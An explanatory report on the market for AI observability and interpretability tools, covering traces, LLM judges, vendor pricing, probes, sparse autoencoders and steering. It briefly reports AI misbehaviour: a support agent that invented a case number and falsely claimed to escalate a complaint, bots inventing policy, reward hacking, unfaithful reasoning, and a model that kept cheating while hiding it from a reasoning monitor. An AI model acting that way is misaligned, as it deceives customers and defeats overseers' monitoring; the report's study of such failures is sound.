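# Commercial demand for AI observability and interpretability tools

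## The tools on sale and the question about demand

A language-model application is software that calls a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies that build these applications buy tools to monitor them. Most of the tools are observability platforms, which record what an application does with each request and show its cost, speed, errors and quality. A smaller group of venture-funded firms sells interpretability tools, which read or change what happens inside the model. Both groups say they help customers understand their AI, but they mean quite different things by it. It is an open question whether paying customers want to understand models or want logs, debugging and alarms.

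In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for a partial refund, but did not get it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it could not be liable for what a chatbot told people, and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

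The only technical evidence in the case was Moffatt's screenshot. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the ruling does not establish whether a language model composed the reply or an employee had written it in advance. Later cases more clearly involve AI-generated answers. Fortune reported that in April 2025 the AI support bot of Cursor, which makes coding software, invented a company policy. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that by July 2026 courts, regulators and insurers were all making businesses pay for invented answers that sound like policy.

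### Record, detection, explanation

If a language-model agent made Air Canada's promise today and the airline wanted to know what had gone wrong, it could buy three different tools.

One is a record of what the application did. It is usually a trace, which stores everything the application did to handle one request, including the text that went into the model, the text that came out, and any database searches or calls to other software. With a trace, an engineer could see whether the agent had fetched an out-of-date policy page or had contradicted the right one. The engineer would fix the search in the first case, and change the instructions, swap the model or block such promises in the second.

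Many public failures seem to be the kind that a record would expose. The shopping agent of Woolworths, the Australian supermarket chain, told customers about its mother because of scripting that the company later removed. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) suggests that the same agent's pricing errors may have come from a weak connection to live price data. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, describes a Facebook support agent that gave a user a case number and told him it had passed his complaint to a human, though it had not opened a ticket. A trace would show this immediately, because it would contain no call to the ticketing system. When the user challenged the agent, it said it had made up the number "to play along". That explanation is another output of the same model, and nobody has checked it against the computation that produced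 the false case number.

A company that wants records pays to store traces, which its engineers open when a customer complains. It would keep paying even if the product never examined the model's internals.

Internal detection instead checks whether a chosen property is present inside the model while it writes a reply. A small classifier called a probe can read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and raise a flag. In the refund case, a probe could flag a reply when the model states a rule for which it has no source, so that the application holds the reply for a human to check. The San Francisco start-up Goodfire sells tools of this general kind. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect, in real time, an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its score by cheating at the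 task.

Such an alarm can work without anyone knowing why the model acted as it did. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) discusses using a model's internals to flag actions taken for abnormal reasons, even when researchers cannot satisfactorily describe those reasons. Even an accurate alarm may not identify the cause, because a probe can find information in the activations that the model never uses, a limitation described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026).

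Demand for internal detection is harder to establish than demand for records because there is a cheap alternative. A second language model can compare the draft reply with company policy, and Mitchell notes that many suppliers of support agents already run a check of this sort before a reply reaches the customer. A purchase is good evidence of demand for internal detection when the company could have used the second model but chose the activation-based alarm because it caught more, cost less or ran faster. Even then, the company may only want a better alarm and have no interest in how the model works.

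That interest is in mechanistic explanation, which identifies the internal computations that caused the model to make this promise. Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour, and a mechanistic explanation is its hardest result to establish because it has to be tested by intervening on the model. Researchers might suspect that a pattern of activations linked to placating upset customers produced the refund promise. To test this, they would suppress the pattern, see whether the promise went away, and check that the agent still answered other questions correctly.

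*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), arranges methods similarly. Behavioural tests show what a model does, probes locate the relevant information, and mechanistic analysis shows how the computation produces the behaviour. If a probe flags deceptive reasoning, they write, researchers still need interventions to tell whether the flag is a false alarm, and more work after that to learn why the model deceives. They think this work is necessary to find intentions that a model's outputs hide, to verify that a model lacks some capability, and to provide guarantees that must hold beyond the inputs tested. They also note that it takes computing power and researchers' time, and slows progress.

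An airline whose AI agent gives a bad refund answer rarely needs a mechanistic explanation. It can correct the policy text, add a check or switch the agent off. The toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap switched off its agent in 2026 after the agent confirmed a wrong price to a customer. The price came from a typo in an email, and the company said it had also isolated the root cause and dealt with it. The sign that a buyer wants mechanistic explanation is that it pays for the causal account itself and then makes a decision that depends on it, such as retraining a model or holding back a release, when a patch would not have been enough.

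### Who buys, and what they can reach

A company's interest in a model's internals matters little if it cannot get at them, and most buyers cannot.

| Buyer | What it usually works with | Can it read activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Application developers | Another company's model, which they call over the internet | Usually not |
| Companies running open-weight models | A model whose parameters they have downloaded | Yes, on machines they control |
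| Model developers | Their own models | Yes |
| Security and compliance teams | Applications that colleagues or suppliers have built | Only if the application's builder can |

Mechanistic work requires access to activations and the ability to intervene on them, which, as Barez and colleagues point out, is often unavailable when a user sees only a model's inputs and outputs. An application developer using a closed model can therefore buy only one of the three products, traces, unless the model's developer chooses to offer the other two. If application developers buy only traces, sales figures alone don't show whether they prefer traces or can't get anything else. Purchases by companies that run open-weight models are better evidence of demand, since those companies can buy any of the three.

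Security and compliance teams use these products for different reasons. They need an alert when an agent accesses data it shouldn't, or a record of what it did to show an auditor afterwards. They have little reason to care whether the alert is based on text or activations, as long as it comes at the right time.

Model developers have the fullest access to their models and show the clearest signs of wanting explanations. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches, its leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. In November OpenAI admitted Goodfire and three research groups to a secure environment on its premises, an arrangement that OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents as independent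 evaluation. Outsiders need some such agreement with the developer to study the internals of a closed model.

However, developers want only limited explanation. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of the mechanisms in neural networks, but has moved towards work that can help safety within about 18 months. That work includes detecting problems by monitoring activations, and explaining individual incidents by tracing unwanted behaviour to its root cause. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) report a similar shift at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that the team can attack directly. If the best-equipped laboratories have narrowed their aims, an airline is unlikely to want a fuller explanation than they do.

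### From server alarms to model internals

Software companies bought monitoring tools long before language models existed. According to *The 10 Coolest AI Observability And Governance Tools Of 2026 (So Far)* (Whiting, 2026), those older tools warn that an application is slowing down, a server is about to fail or a network has too much traffic. A language-model application can pass all these checks and still give a wrong reply, such as promising a refund that does not exist.

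LangChain, a company that grew out of a free toolkit for building language-model applications, opened an early product for this problem, LangSmith, to a limited group of testers on 18 July 2023. LangChain's *Announcing LangSmith* (2023) argues that prototypes had become easy to build but reliable products had not, since something that works about 30% of the time is good enough for a Twitter demonstration but nowhere near good enough for customers. It says developers had no straightforward way to answer the question "what's happening in these models?" and lists nine recurring obstacles. Four concern understanding the final text sent to the model, the text it returned, the order of the calls, and how users behaved. The other five concern token counts (a measure of how much text the model handles), costs, delays, and the lack of good test data and good measures of quality. None of the nine requires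 looking at activations, and LangChain said that all of them had parallels in ordinary software engineering.

LangSmith opened to everyone in February 2024 (Gola, 2024, *Announcing the General Availability of LangSmith and Our Series A*). Rivals such as Arize, Braintrust and Comet now sell platforms that combine traces with automated scoring of outputs, and older infrastructure companies have entered the market through acquisitions. Whiting reports that the database company ClickHouse bought the tracing firm Langfuse in January 2026, and that Cisco bought the observability start-up Galileo in April, planning to pair it with Splunk, its existing monitoring product.

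Interpretability reached the market about a year after LangSmith. In August 2024 Goodfire announced its seed round, one of the earliest investments in an interpretability company. In *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, Deng (2024) promised developers insight into their models' internal processes and controls precise enough to compare with "brain surgery", and said they might need less retraining and less trial and error with prompts. Like LangChain's announcement, this one uses the word "debug", but Goodfire's customers would debug by examining a model's internal processing instead of the inputs and outputs that LangChain's customers would read.

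### What would count as evidence

The best evidence of demand would be a customer that had alternatives, paid a known price, and renewed. Private companies seldom publish these details, so most of the evidence is indirect, and each kind can mislead in a different way.

Investment reflects investors' forecasts of demand. When Goodfire raised its seed money, a partner at the lead investor said that the company's tools "will serve as a fundamental primitive in AI development", and the partner's firm stood to profit if that forecast came true. Acquisitions are firmer evidence of demand because the acquirer is in a sense a customer, but it may want the staff or the customer list as much as the technology.

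Surveys have two problems. The first is that sellers run many of them or borrow the results. Deng's announcement cites a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders had suffered at least one bad consequence from unintended model behaviour. That figure doesn't tell us which remedy those leaders would buy, and they might spend the money on better testing or on people to check the answers. The second problem is that "understanding" has more than one meaning. Whiting writes that AI observability focuses on "understanding the AI's reasoning process", but the tasks he lists are tracking how prompts perform, watching for hallucinations and detecting drift in the data, which all produce records and scores. A Goodfire investor, quoted in Goodfire's announcement of its next funding round, uses the word in a very different sense when saying that the company will help enterprises "truly understand,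 guide, and control" their AI. A manager who ticks a box marked "understanding" could mean either.

Lists of named customers are weaker evidence of paid demand than they look. LangChain's launch announcement quotes people at Snowflake and the Boston Consulting Group, but LangSmith was still in closed testing, and the consultant calls the firm an early "design partner". A design partner tries an unfinished product and suggests changes, and often pays little or nothing for it. Goodfire describes developing its own platform "in partnership with customers", which also leaves unclear how much those customers paid. In *Partnering with LangChain*, Huang reports 70,000 sign-ups for LangSmith and more than 5,000 companies using it each month, which is good evidence that developers found traces useful. But the figures do not separate paying companies from the rest, and Huang's firm, Sequoia Capital,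 was announcing its own investment in LangChain at the time.

Comparative tests can show whether activations reveal problems that a reader of the outputs would miss, but not whether anyone will pay for that extra information. Some of the tests also come from firms that sell probes. Reported deployments are closer to real use, though companies like to publicise their successes, and a trial may end without a contract. Legal duties to keep records produce fairly dependable sales, but a purchase made for that reason shows only that the buyer wants to comply.

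## How tracing and evaluation platforms work and what they charge for

Suppose an airline's refund agent, running on a closed model, repeats the mistake of Air Canada's chatbot and tells a bereaved customer who has already travelled that they have 90 days to claim the reduced fare. To find out where the 90-day figure came from, the airline's engineers need a trace of the agent's steps. The application produces a trace only if it contains instrumentation, which is code that reports each step to the observability platform as it happens.

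Much of this code comes ready-made. Datadog is one of the large server-monitoring companies, and its *Agent Observability* documentation describes a Python library that detects calls to OpenAI, Anthropic, LangChain and Amazon's Bedrock service. The library records each call's duration, errors and token counts without developers having to change their own code. Developers add instrumentation by hand for steps that such a library doesn't detect, such as a lookup in the airline's own booking system.

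### The refund request as a trace

Each step becomes a span with a start time, a duration and usually the step's input and output. Spans are nested, so the outermost span covers the whole request, and the span for a tool call contains the span for a database query it triggered. The trace below is invented and assumes that the model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

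| Span | Start (s) | Duration (s) | Tokens in | Tokens out | Cost | Stored content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Refund agent | 0.0 | 5.0 | 7,500 | 300 | $0.0270 | Customer's question; final reply |
| 1.1 Model call | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1,200 | 60 | $0.0045 | Instructions and question; request to search the fare policy |
| 1.2 Policy search | 0.9 | 0.4 | – | – | – | Search words; one policy page |
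| 1.2.1 Database query | 0.9 | 0.3 | – | – | – | Query; page text, last edited three years ago |
| 1.3 Model call | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2,900 | 40 | $0.0093 | The above plus the policy page; request for the booking |
| 1.4 Booking lookup | 2.1 | 0.5 | – | – | – | Ticket number; fare and date of issue |
| 1.5 Model call | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3,400 | 200 | $0.0132 | The above plus the booking; reply promising 90 days |

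An engineer who opens this trace finds the fault in span 1.2.1, where the database returned an old page that still allowed claims after travel. The model repeated the page's contents, so the engineer can fix the fault by deleting the page.

The same table shows where the time and money go. The three model calls take four of the five seconds. Input tokens account for 83% of the cost because each call sends the model everything that came before, including the full policy page. Shortening that page would save more than shortening the replies. The dollar figures in a real trace are estimates. Datadog calculates them from token counts and the model providers' public prices, so a company with a negotiated discount would see a higher cost than it actually pays.

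### A common vocabulary that is still unfinished

If one vendor's library labels a step "completion" and another vendor's platform uses the label "chat", the platform can't add up the tokens correctly. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose standards many companies already use for ordinary server monitoring, is writing shared names for such data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers inputs and outputs, metrics, model calls and agents. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the name of a model-call span should be the operation followed by the model, so spans 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 would all have the same name on any platform. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets naming rules for steps such as creating an agent.

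The conventions are in use but have no stable version. In April 2026 the documents for model calls and agents both had the status "Development", meaning names may still change. Greptime (2026), a database company, wrote in May that the core concepts had settled and that building on them was "a reasonable bet", though the project had set no public date for a stable release. In June the project moved the conventions to their own repository to speed up their development. Wang (2026), writing for the infrastructure company TrueFoundry, reported that this repository had no official release as of 21 August. Developers can currently keep an application on the older names or opt in to the newest experimental ones.

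Although the standard is unfinished, it makes it easier to change vendors. Langfuse tells LangSmith's customers that they can redirect their OpenTelemetry data and see their first traces in Langfuse the same day, leaving the old traces to expire. Langfuse is trying to win those customers, but they can in fact redirect their data this way, which probably limits what any vendor can charge for collecting traces alone. Vendors have more room to compete on what they do with the traces afterwards, which is mostly evaluation.

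### Evaluation before and after release

Half a million traces a month is too many for people to read, so evaluation replaces most of the reading with scores. Evaluation usually starts before customers see the application.

The airline would assemble a test set, perhaps 200 past questions about refunds with the correct answer to each, and run every new version of the agent against it. Ordinary code can do some of the scoring, such as checking that the agent retrieved the current policy page or that its reply contains no euro amount for a ticket sold in dollars. A person or another language model has to judge whether a reply is misleading.

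Human judgment is the reference standard for evaluation, but it is slow. The platforms put chosen traces into a review queue, where staff who know the fare rules mark them right or wrong. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners build evaluations and found that they revised their criteria as they graded. A team therefore can't write a complete set of rules for a machine in advance, because people think of some rules only after seeing the outputs.

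An LLM judge is a language model that receives a question, a reply and marking instructions, and returns a score. Its reliability depends a lot on the task. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 and human experts choose the better of two replies to open-ended questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other (81%). With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. But when the researchers swapped the order of two similar replies, GPT-4's verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when the instructions included a reference solution.

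The maths result matters more to the airline than the 85%, because a refund promise is right or wrong, and a judge without the current policy is in much the same position as GPT-4 without the reference solution. Specialist subjects are also harder to judge. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks*, found that experts agreed with LLM judges on which reply was better 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. These studies tested models now at least two generations old, and current ones are probably better judges.

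Even a better model can raise mostly false alarms when bad replies are rare. Suppose 1% of the airline's 500,000 monthly replies are wrong, and a judge catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the good ones. It would find 4,500 of the 5,000 bad replies and raise 24,750 false alarms, so about 15% of its flags would be correct. Its verdicts would match a careful human's 95% of the time, but a judge that never flagged anything would score 99%. A buyer should ask what share of bad replies a judge catches and what share of its flags are wrong, because a single agreement figure can hide both.

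Once the agent is live, the platform can score real traffic as it arrives, but the cost adds up quickly. LangChain's *Pricing* lists 1.5 cents per evaluation for LangChain's own judge, which looks for signs that a user perceived an error. Scoring all of 500,000 monthly requests would cost $7,500 a month, while scoring one in twenty would cost $375, so a company on a tight budget has good reason to score a sample.

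The last step turns failures into tests. In the refund case, an engineer would save the customer's question with the correct answer, delete the old policy page, and check that the agent now gets it right. Every later version would have to pass the same test. On its product page for *Agent Observability*, Datadog presents this loop of production traces, human labels and repeat tests as the core of the product. After a year or two, the saved tests may be worth more to the airline than the platform that helped build them.

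### Five platforms compared

LangSmith, Langfuse, Braintrust, Arize and Datadog all record traces and help score them. They differ mainly in their other features.

| Platform | Hosting | What it adds to traces and scores |
|---|---|---|
| LangSmith | LangChain's servers; the customer's own only on the top plan | Close links to LangChain's toolkit, hosting for the agents themselves, automated diagnosis of failures |
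| Langfuse | Langfuse's servers, or the customer's own without charge | Open-source code, management of prompt versions; does not run agents |
| Braintrust | Braintrust's servers; other arrangements on the top plan | Emphasis on evaluation, with unlimited test sets and experiments on every plan |
| Arize | Arize's servers (AX), or the customer's own without charge (Phoenix) | A free open-source product beside the paid one |
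| Datadog | Datadog's servers | Links from an agent's trace to the company's databases, servers and user sessions |

The platforms suit different buyers. A company that already uses Datadog to monitor its servers can trace a slow refund reply to an overloaded database without leaving the product. A hospital that isn't allowed to send patients' conversations to an outside supplier would look first at Langfuse or Phoenix. A team that built its agent with LangChain's toolkit can get traces from LangSmith by changing one setting. Arize's direction is less certain than the others', because the monitoring company Dynatrace agreed to acquire it in August 2026.

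Several of these products now offer to explain failures as well as record them. LangSmith's Engine reads new traces every six hours, groups the failures, diagnoses their causes and proposes changes to prompts or code. Datadog has a similar feature that reports the "root cause" of recurring cost and reliability problems. Both look for causes in the application, such as a badly worded instruction or a tool that keeps returning errors. The functions that LangChain, Langfuse, Braintrust and Datadog list on their price pages work on text, timings and counts, and none reads a model's activations.

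### The bill for 500,000 requests

Each vendor bills for something different, so the monthly fees on their price pages are nearly useless for comparison. The estimates below assume that the airline's agent handles 500,000 requests a month and that each produces the trace shown earlier, with seven spans, three model calls and 7,800 tokens of text. They also assume that code that calls no model scores each request once, and that five employees use the platform. They use list prices from autumn 2026, before tax and volume discounts. The fifth column shows the effect of ten times as many steps, model calls and tokens per request.

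| Plan | What the vendor counts | Monthly quantity | Bill | Bill with ten times the steps | Traces available for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangSmith Plus | Traces, users | 500,000 traces, 5 users | $2,645 | $2,645 | 14 days |
| Langfuse Core | Traces, spans, scores | 4.5 million units | $346 | $2,421 | 90 days |
| Braintrust Pro | Data, scores | 43.8 GB, 500,000 scores | $1,040 | $2,223 | 30 days |
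| Arize AX Pro | Spans, data | 3.5 million spans, 43.8 GB | $2,911 | $29,294 | 30 days |
| Datadog Pro | Model calls | 1.5 million calls | $650 | $5,375 | 15 days |

The LangSmith figure is the least certain. LangChain charges $39 per user and includes 10,000 traces, leaving 490,000 to pay for. Langfuse's comparison of the two products, checked in November, and CostBench's *All LangSmith Plans & Pricing*, a price tracker's page from October, both list half a cent per extra trace. An earlier guide from a competitor, *LangSmith pricing at a glance (June 2026)* (2026), lists half that rate, which would lower the total to $1,420. The estimate uses the later, higher rate. It leaves out any charge for the scoring runs, although LangChain's definition of a trace includes an evaluator's run.

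A default setting can raise the LangSmith bill further. According to LangChain's *Data retention*, when an automatic evaluator scores a trace, LangSmith moves that trace to a more expensive tier that keeps it for longer, unless the customer has switched this off. At a quarter of a cent each, upgrading all 500,000 traces adds $1,250 and brings the total to $3,895. LangChain reasons that scored traces are more interesting, so customers will want to keep them and should pay more for them.

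According to Langfuse's *Billable Units*, a trace, each span inside it and each score count as one unit each, which makes nine per request here. Langfuse's *Pricing* lists the first 100,000 units as included in the plan, the next 900,000 at $8 per 100,000, and those from one million to ten million at $7 per 100,000. The units here therefore cost $317, plus $29 for the Core plan. The Pro plan costs $170 more and keeps traces available for three years.

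Braintrust's *Predictable pricing. Designed to scale* lists a $249 plan that includes 5 GB of data and 50,000 scores. Braintrust's calculator counts 65 million tokens as 0.73 GB, so the airline's 3.9 billion tokens come to about 43.8 GB. The data beyond the included 5 GB costs $116 at $3 per GB. The extra 450,000 scores cost $675, almost two-thirds of the bill. If the airline scored only one request in ten, it would pay about $365.

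Arize's *Pricing* lists the $50 fee, which covers 50,000 spans and 10 GB. Beyond that, Arize charges $0.0008 per span and $3 per GB, according to Langfuse, which took the rates from Arize's page in October. Almost the whole bill is for spans. An airline facing $29,294 for longer traces would negotiate a contract or run Phoenix on its own machines with no usage fee.

Datadog bills only for model calls, not for tool calls or searches (*Pricing*). On an annual contract, 1.5 million model calls cost $650, with the first 100,000 costing $160 and the rest $490. Without a commitment, the same usage costs $940. Having an LLM judge read every reply would add 500,000 model calls, which would cost another $175 on the annual contract, plus the model provider's charges.

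No platform is cheapest for everyone. Langfuse is much cheaper than LangSmith when each request takes seven steps, but that advantage is mostly gone when it takes seventy. Langfuse's own ten-step example shows it to be six times cheaper, though the company acknowledges in a note that the gap narrows as traces get longer. The bill also depends on how developers divide conversations into traces. The June guide to LangSmith's prices describes a support agent that handles 50,000 conversations a month, with six turns in each. At the June rate, the bill is about $295 if the developers record each conversation as one trace and about $920 if they start a new trace at every turn.

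At 2.7 cents a request, the airline pays its model provider $13,500 a month, and the bills in the fourth column are 3% to 22% of that. An engineer who used the traces to shorten the policy page could recover the cost of the cheaper subscriptions in the first month. Such savings are a commercial reason to buy traces, even for a company whose model has never given an embarrassing reply.

Spending on diagnosis would be more informative. LangChain estimates that one run of Engine costs between $7 and $45. Four runs a day for 30 days would cost $840 to $5,400, which at the upper end is twice the cost of the traces that Engine reads. If many customers leave it switched on, they are paying for explanations of how their application failed, which reveal little about how the model works. Sales figures also understate demand for records, because a company that runs Langfuse or Phoenix on its own machines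 may use it heavily and pay the vendor nothing.

### What a trace can and cannot establish

Engineers can use a good trace to establish what the application did and to test cause and effect by changing an input and watching the output. The airline's engineers could replace the old policy page with the current one, run the request twenty times, and count how often the promise of 90 days appears. If the promise disappears, they have good evidence that the old page caused the mistake.

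Traces can be incomplete. If another team's software rewrites customers' questions before they reach the agent, and nobody has instrumented that software, the trace begins with the rewritten question and doesn't show that it was changed. LangSmith rejects any steps beyond the first 25,000 in a trace, a limit that only a very long-running agent would reach. Much more often, data is missing because the customer chose to record less. Langfuse advises customers who want a smaller bill to send only a sample of their traces or to log only essential data. An airline that kept one trace in ten would usually have no record of the conversation a passenger complained about.

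Records also expire. LangSmith keeps standard traces for 14 days and its longest-lived ones for 180. The tribunal in Jake Moffatt's case against Air Canada ruled more than a year after the chatbot's reply, so neither kind of trace would have lasted until the ruling unless the airline had saved a copy elsewhere.

In the hardest case, the trace is complete but still doesn't explain the mistake. Suppose the search had returned the current policy, the model had received it in full, and the reply had promised 90 days anyway. The engineers could vary the wording of the prompt to learn what makes the error more or less common, but the trace would not show what happened in the model between the input and the output.

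Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out what determined the answer, so it may not fully explain it. A trace can store whatever reasoning the model's developer makes available, which in some cases is only a summary. Even so, one Datadog customer, the security company Twine, praises the product for giving it "complete visibility into our agents' reasoning".

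In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with prompts biased towards a particular answer. In some prompts, the right answer to every worked example was (A), and in others the user suggested an answer. The biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task. The models almost never mentioned the biases in their explanations, and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

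Models trained to reason at length do better, but still often leave out what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

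These results show that a model's written reasoning is not a reliable account of what caused its answer, but it can still be useful. The models could easily use the hints without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models have much more trouble hiding what they are doing when a task is hard enough that they have to work through it in writing.

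In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one language model to monitor another that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The monitor caught 60% of the cheating from the model's actions alone and 95% when it could also read the model's reasoning. But this kind of monitoring can become less reliable if developers train a model to avoid reasoning that looks like cheating. When the researchers did this, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

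A line in the reasoning such as "the customer is upset, so I should offer something" is therefore worth testing. The airline's engineers can send the same question as a cheerful customer and count the promises the agent makes. If the promises stop, that result would justify changing the agent's instructions.

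## How interpretability products work and who can use them

If the airline's engineers cannot tell from a complete trace why the refund agent promised 90 days, they need the model's activations. Suppose the agent now runs on an open-weight model on the airline's own machines.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token. In Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, each list has 4,096 numbers. Interpretability products score these lists, split them into labelled parts, or change them while the model is running.

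### Probes

To build a probe, the engineers could collect two groups of past replies. In one group the model stated a rule for which it had no source, and in the other every rule came from the policy page. They record the activations at one layer for each reply and average them within each group. Subtracting one average from the other gives the difference-in-means direction:

d = average(unsupported) − average(supported)

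To score a new reply with activations x, they take the dot product of d and x. That means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

score = d · x = d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + … + dₙxₙ

The table below illustrates this with invented activations of three numbers each. The unsupported replies average (2, 2, 1) and the supported ones average (0, 2, 2), so d is (2, 0, −1).

| Reply | Activations | Score |
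|---|---|---|
| Unsupported rule, A | (3, 1, 1) | 5 |
| Unsupported rule, B | (1, 3, 1) | 1 |
| Supported rule, C | (1, 2, 3) | −1 |
| Supported rule, D | (−1, 2, 1) | −3 |
| New reply | (2, 5, 1) | 3 |

The two groups have average scores of 3 and −2, and a natural threshold is the midpoint, 0.5. The new reply scores 3, so the application would hold it for a human to check. The reply's second number is its largest, but it doesn't affect the score because the two groups had the same average for that number.

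The calculation takes almost no compute. A dot product of 4,096 numbers takes 4,096 multiplications, while Llama 3 8B needs about eight billion to produce one token. An airline that already runs its own model could score every reply this way. Using LangChain's LLM judge for the same traffic would cost it $7,500 a month.

Choosing the examples is the difficult part. If upset customers wrote most of the questions in the first group, d will partly measure whether the customer is upset, and the probe will flag correct replies to grieving passengers. The engineers can check for this by testing the probe on replies that gave invented rules to calm customers. If bad replies are rare, most of the probe's alarms may be false, as with an LLM judge.

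Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said in the second half of 2026 that nearly every leading laboratory, except perhaps OpenAI, already uses safeguards based on probes in its own services. He said Anthropic uses such techniques to decide when to move a request from its Mythos model to a weaker one. Balsam made these claims in *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He was describing other companies' systems, and Goodfire sells related tools.

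### Sparse autoencoders

Engineers can build a probe only for a property they have already thought of and can find examples of. A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes the one behind the company's first public demonstration, in September 2024, which worked on layer 19 of Llama 3 8B. It has two steps:

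h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

The first step turns the activations x into a longer list, h, with one number for the strength of each feature. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. The second step adds up the active features to rebuild an approximation of the activations, x̂. Training adjusts the numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make the following loss as small as possible:

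L = ‖x − x̂‖² + β‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by β, a number that the researchers set. Without the penalty, the network could use hundreds of features for every token, and a person would struggle to make sense of them.

Suppose β is 0.3 and the network could represent a token in two ways. The first has a squared error of 0.5 and feature strengths that add up to 6, for a loss of 2.3. The second has a larger error, 0.9, but feature strengths that add up to only 4, for a loss of 2.1. Training favours the second because its loss is lower, so the network becomes somewhat less accurate but its features stay few and weak.

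The features therefore omit some of what the model computes. Goodfire acknowledged in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* that its autoencoders captured only a fraction of the larger model's computation, and that early evidence suggested scale alone would not capture the rest.

Features also come without names. To name them, Goodfire collected passages in which each feature was active and asked Claude what they had in common. It then checked labels by testing whether a language model could use them to tell which passages activated the feature. This often worked, but Goodfire found it could fail for many of the most influential features. Those features tend to be active on punctuation and formatting tokens, and Claude would name them after the token instead of the information about the conversation that the model stores there. So if the airline's engineers find a feature called "reassuring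 upset people" active on the token "90", they have a lead to follow up.

### Steering

The second step of the autoencoder only adds features together, which makes a feature easy to change. Raising the strength of feature i by an amount Δ changes the activations from x to

x + Δwᵢ

where wᵢ is the column of W₂ that belongs to that feature. Everything else in x stays the same, including whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, and the model carries on through its remaining layers with the altered numbers. A negative Δ suppresses the feature.

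The side effects grow with the size of the change. Goodfire asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate.

| Steering strength | Reply |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few touches of pirate speech |
| 0.5 | Style changes fully |
| 0.6 | Most facts correct, but the galaxy's size is wrong |
| 1.0 | Many facts wrong, with nautical units such as knots |
| 1.4 | Every factual claim wrong |

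Claude was asked to grade these replies only for coherence and pirate style, so it gave the last one a high score despite its factual errors. Steering an airline's agent to sound less apologetic could similarly damage the agent's recall of fare rules, so the airline would have to rerun its refund tests at every steering setting.

The airline would usually want to suppress features, which is less dependable than amplifying them. Goodfire often had to suppress several near-duplicate features to prevent one behaviour, and it suggested that later layers might restore a removed feature. Some features had little or no effect whether amplified or suppressed, even when they looked much like others that worked.

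Balsam now has an explanation for why steering worked only within a narrow range of strengths. Models seem to arrange some concepts along curves, such as the days of the week around a circle. A straight push from Monday towards Friday passes through the middle of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any day, and the model's output breaks down. Balsam said on The Cognitive Revolution that following the curve works far better. To use this in a product, a company first has to find the right curve for each behaviour, which is harder than picking one feature from a list.

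### From detection to explanation

Probe scores and lists of active features are both forms of internal detection. Engineers get closer to a mechanistic explanation when they measure what the features do.

Goodfire's demonstration first estimated how much a small increase in each feature would raise the model's preference for its chosen token over the average token. It then added up these effects across the whole text and listed the features with the largest totals. The user could steer those features and see how the reply changed.

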